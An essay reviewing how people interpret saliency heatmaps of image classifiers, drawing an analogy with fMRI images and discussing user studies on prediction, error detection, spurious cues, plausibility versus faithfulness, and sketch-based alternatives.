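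Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *From ‘blobs’ to mental states*, describes the physical steps behind a brain scan image. Active neurons use more oxygen, and fresh blood arrives three to five seconds later. Blood that has given up its oxygen is weakly magnetic, which affects the radio signal the scanner records from cubes of tissue about 3 millimetres wide. According to Roskies, researchers then subtract the signal from a comparison task and average many scans, sometimes from several people. They run a statistical test and colour the places that pass it. The same scans can produce a very different image if the researchers choose another comparison task, and viewers can't tell from the image which one they chose.

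The philosopher Klein, whom Gomez-Lavin quotes, argues that the colours in fMRI images show the results of significance tests, so the images are not maps of activation. In a system as densely connected as the brain, a significance test alone is poor evidence of what a region does. Klein recommends using the images to decide where to analyse the data further. He doesn't conclude that fMRI itself is unreliable.

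| Step | Brain image | Heatmap of a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers want to know | What a region of the brain does | What the classifier relies on |
| What they measure | A magnetic effect of blood flow | Activations, gradients or changes in a score |
| What they compare it with | A second task | A baseline, a partly covered photograph, or nothing |
| What they average over | Scans, and sometimes people | Positions in a layer, noisy copies or steps from a baseline, depending on the method |
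| What they leave out | Places that fail the test | Often negative values, or values below a threshold |
| What lies under the colours | A scan of the brain | The photograph given to the classifier |

Brain imaging often infers neural activity from blood flow, and the link between the two is uncertain. Researchers don't need that inference for a neural network, because they can read every weight and activation directly. They can also run the same photograph twice with the same result, and change a single unit to see what happens. The two methods are much more alike in the later steps, which turn measurements into a picture. A viewer can't tell which baseline or threshold was used by looking at a heatmap, just as they can't tell which comparison task was used by looking at a brain image.

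Measuring a network completely doesn't fully answer Klein's objection either. Most heatmaps don't involve significance tests, but nearly every pixel has some effect on nearly every logit. An exact list of these effects doesn't explain what the network uses each pixel for. But Klein's advice is much easier to follow with a network. If a heatmap shows red on the water beside an elephant, a researcher can paint out the water and run the classifier again.

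In one respect, heatmaps are easier to misread than brain images. The position of a colour in a brain image shows where in the brain something happened, but a heatmap's colours describe a network that doesn't appear in the photograph beneath them.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

If a heatmap helps people understand a classifier, they should be able to predict its answers to new photographs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps, and repeated the procedure twice with other photographs. One control group saw maps of visually striking areas, made without the classifier.

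There were three tasks, each with about 240 participants after screening. In the first, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by relying on backgrounds such as snow and grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. These are the percentages of correct predictions in the last session:

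| What participants saw while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map made without the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Covering parts of the photograph | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

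Over all three sessions, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and covering parts of the photograph gave a statistically significant improvement for huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so for leaves. No method helped with foxes.

The husky result is good evidence that people can learn something true about a classifier from heatmaps. The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animals. But the result doesn't show that they read the colours correctly. A participant could discover that snow matters just by noticing that the red repeatedly appears on the background. She could believe that red marks where the classifier "looks", or that it shows a probability, and still make the right predictions.

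Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed for foxes because they show where the important pixels are but not what matters about them, which was also the problem with Duede's eagle. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only three tasks, which differed in other ways too.

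In the same study, the heatmaps that scored best on a deletion test weren't the most useful, and may even have been less useful than others. This might mean that people struggle to use faithful heatmaps, but the result is hard to interpret because deletion tests are a doubtful measure of faithfulness.

### Recognising a wrong answer

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. Its 19 studies, with 50 participants each, covered two kinds of heatmap and two methods that compare parts of a photograph with examples from training. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with an explanation of the classifier's answer, but not the name of the species. Those shown Grad-CAM heatmaps believed 72.4% of the correct answers and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

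Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, since participants tended to believe an answer once it came with an explanation. But the heatmaps may also have contained few signs that an answer was wrong. If a classifier mistakes one sparrow for another, its evidence for the wrong species is probably on the sparrow too. A heatmap with red on the wing could then be quite accurate without looking suspicious.

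In another task, participants saw heatmaps for four answers and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A heatmap represents how the classifier arrived at a score, so even a faithful one may not show whether the answer is correct.

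A fairer test of how people read heatmaps is to ask them which of the four answers the classifier itself gave. With Grad-CAM, participants identified the classifier's answer in 69.2% of responses when that answer was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%, so participants got some information about the classifier from the heatmaps.

The same question should have been easy with BagNet, which classifies a photograph using evidence from small regions. BagNet adds up the values in each class's heatmap and chooses the class with the highest total, so participants only had to find the reddest heatmap. They answered correctly 50.4% of the time when BagNet's classification was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong.

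This suggests that knowing the key may not be enough. Suppose each heatmap has 1,000 values, and the averages for two species are 0.30 and 0.31. The totals are 300 and 310, so BagNet predicts the second species, but hardly anyone could see the difference in the colours. Printing the totals beside the heatmaps would solve this particular problem.

### Finding a cue the classifier shouldn't use

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the classifier's predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

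| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the background-reliant classifier didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. For the classifier trained with wrong labels, participants relied overwhelmingly on its answers. The paper concludes that people failed to identify defective classifiers from heatmaps. That seems slightly too strong for the gradient and SmoothGrad, where the median rating of the background-reliant classifier fell from 4 to 2. Participants doubted that classifier but weren't sure enough to reject it.

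People often don't know in advance which cue a classifier might be misusing. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier had learned the cue, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as relying on the cue if adding it changed the classifier's answer to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time.

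One study asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Only some of them were told about possible misleading cues. None of the explanations, including SmoothGrad heatmaps, worked for participants who weren't told. For those who were, only a method based on concept activation vectors was effective, and only when the cues were visible.

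Heatmaps can miss an unknown cue because they can only highlight what is in the image. Suppose a classifier estimates children's ages from X-rays of their hands and has learned to associate a hospital's tag with the youngest group. A heatmap for an X-ray without the tag can't highlight the tag. Someone who already suspects the tag can find an X-ray that has one and make a heatmap for the youngest group, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend in their 2022 paper. But they also found that heatmaps can suggest reliance on a cue the classifier doesn't use, so a highlighted tag may be a false alarm.

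This may also explain why heatmaps were more useful for huskies and wolves. The background took up much of every photograph, and participants could compare the heatmaps with the classifier's answers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare how well different explanations reveal them, and according to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective. But even if the explanations contain the necessary information, people might not notice it.

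### Plausible and faithful heatmaps

A heatmap is plausible if it highlights what people would have highlighted, and faithful if it highlights what the network relies on. It can be both only when the network relies on the same things people do.

*On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) compares seven heatmap methods for CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. In a survey, 33 people, about half of them students, looked at seven artworks and marked the regions of each that were relevant to two words or phrases, such as "snake" in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*. They then ranked the seven heatmaps by how well each matched the marked regions.

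Participants generally preferred CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM, and ranked Grad-CAM and two related methods near the bottom. Their agreement varied by word. Schneider measures it with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.83 for the flowers in a painting by Monet and 0.71 for the snake, but low for "lustful" and "Sphinx".

These rankings measure plausibility, because participants compared the heatmaps with their own judgements. A program that outlined the snake without using CLIP could have come first. The participants' judgements were also sometimes wrong. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, many marked other women as the Virgin Mary, and a heatmap that matched their answers would have contained the same mistake.

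Schneider also tested the methods on nearly 2,000 artworks in which other people had drawn boxes around figures and objects. On one of the two collections, the box derived from CLIP Surgery's heatmap overlapped sufficiently with the correct box in 52.3% of cases, compared with 26.8% for Grad-CAM. The test measures how well a method finds objects, which is useful for searching an archive but doesn't show that the heatmaps are faithful to the model. LeGrad also used a different version of CLIP from the other methods in this test, so its score partly reflects that version.

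Implausible heatmaps can still be informative. When the word "thief" was tested on Antonello da Messina's painting of the Crucifixion, two methods weakly highlighted both thieves, while LeGrad highlighted only the feet of one. Schneider infers that CLIP has no stable visual concept of a thief. Schneider may be right, but the methods may also have failed to show what CLIP uses. Researchers could check by painting out the thieves and measuring whether CLIP still matches the image to the word equally well.

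In HIVE, participants' confidence in a classifier's answer had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM heatmap located the object. How well a heatmap locates an object is therefore not a reliable measure of how convincing people find it.

### Teaching the key

One response to these results is to teach viewers what the colours mean. Heatmaps need this more than photographs do, because viewers cannot tell by looking at a red patch whether it represents a gradient or the effect of covering that area. The radiologists in Gandomkar and colleagues' experiment followed an incorrect key, so reading the heatmaps more carefully would not have led them to the right interpretation.

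The experiments also suggest that teaching may not be enough. Kim and colleagues explained each method in simple terms, showed examples, and let participants reread the explanation during the task. Participants rated their own understanding at an average of 3.7 out of 5 before starting, yet many couldn't identify BagNet's answer. The average fell to 3.5 after they saw their results.

None of these experiments compared people who had learned the full key with people who hadn't, so we don't know how much teaching it would help. A test could show two groups the same heatmaps, giving one group a complete caption and the other a colour bar labelled "low" to "high". Both groups would predict what happens to the logit when someone covers a red patch or slightly brightens it. This would test their understanding of the heatmaps rather than their trust in the classifier.

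### Changing the display

The other response is to design displays that people will interpret correctly without special training. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, replace the heatmap with a sketch. For a classifier of facial expressions, their system first predicts which muscle movements are present, such as raised eyebrows, and uses Grad-CAM to locate them. It extracts lines from those parts of the photograph and then adjusts a small number of curved strokes to minimise

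$$L = -\cos(z_s, z_x) - 0.1\cos(z_s, z_y) + 0.01\,\kappa.$$

CLIP represents the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label as lists of numbers, $z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$. The cosine of two lists is higher when they are more alike, and $\kappa$ penalises sharply curved strokes. The sketch should therefore resemble the photograph and suggest the label, such as "happy".

In a timed experiment, 176 people saw faces for between a thirtieth and a sixth of a second and chose one of six expressions. At the shortest duration, they chose the classifier's label more often with the sketches than with the photographs. With slightly more time, they also recalled the relevant muscle movements better from the sketches than from any other display except the photographs. Participants did worst with heatmaps alone, which is unsurprising because they couldn't see the faces underneath.

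These results show that the sketches communicate expressions quickly. They are much weaker evidence about the classifier, because participants reported which expression the image conveyed, and the system had optimised the sketch to convey the predicted one. If a classifier recognised happy faces by bright lighting, everyone could still answer "happy" to a sketch of a smile. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sketching process goes beyond the original model and call it a plausible rationalisation.

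Sketches also introduce new features that viewers can misread. In interviews about skin lesions, ten people without clinical training used heatmaps, outlines and sketches to look for signs of melanoma. One found a heatmap too blurred to show the lesion's border. Another said the disconnected lines in a sketch helped him confirm that the border was irregular. An irregular border may well produce disconnected lines, but a system that draws with a limited number of strokes may also produce them.

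Viewers might be less likely to misread a simpler design. A researcher could show a photograph of an elephant beside muddy water twice, once intact and once with the water painted out, and print the probability of "elephant" under each version. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.4, viewers can see what changed and by how much without interpreting any colours. They might still overlook that a photograph with a painted patch is unlike those the classifier normally receives, and a few such pairs can't cover every part of the image. But the most obvious conclusion, that painting out the water lowered the classifier's probability of "elephant", would be true.

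### Can a distorted explanation give understanding?

Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that an explanation doesn't have to be completely accurate to be useful. His main example is LIME, which makes small changes to an input, records how the classifier responds, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Critics object that LIME offers only a rationalisation, because it calculates differently from the classifier and sometimes gives different answers.

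Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from models that misrepresent their targets. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as though its molecules didn't interact. Their interactions hardly affect the pressure under many conditions. Leaving them out makes the law simpler and signals that they aren't important in those cases. Similarly, LIME may grey out parts of an image that have a small effect on the classifier. By design, it also ignores what would happen if the input changed drastically, so that users can focus on small changes.

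This is a good reply to the view that every simplification is a deception. But as Fleisher describes it, leaving something out works as a signal only if competent users recognise that the omission is deliberate. A chemist knows that gas molecules interact, but a heatmap viewer may not know that a blank area can still affect the score, and will then mistake the simplification for a fact. Fleisher's argument is a further reason to teach viewers the key, including which effects the display leaves out.

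Fleisher's account also permits displays that distort, such as sketches, as long as the distortion helps people understand the classifier. Fleisher says we should judge explanations like other scientific models, partly by their predictive success, and concedes that many current uses may not meet this standard. LIME and SHAP, for instance, often rank different inputs as most important. By this standard, the Grad-CAM heatmaps for huskies and wolves did well because they helped people predict the classifier's answers, while those for foxes did not. Nobody has yet reported the same test for Zhang and colleagues' sketches. In such a test, participants would study sketches together with the classifier's answers, then predict its answers for new faces without sketches.
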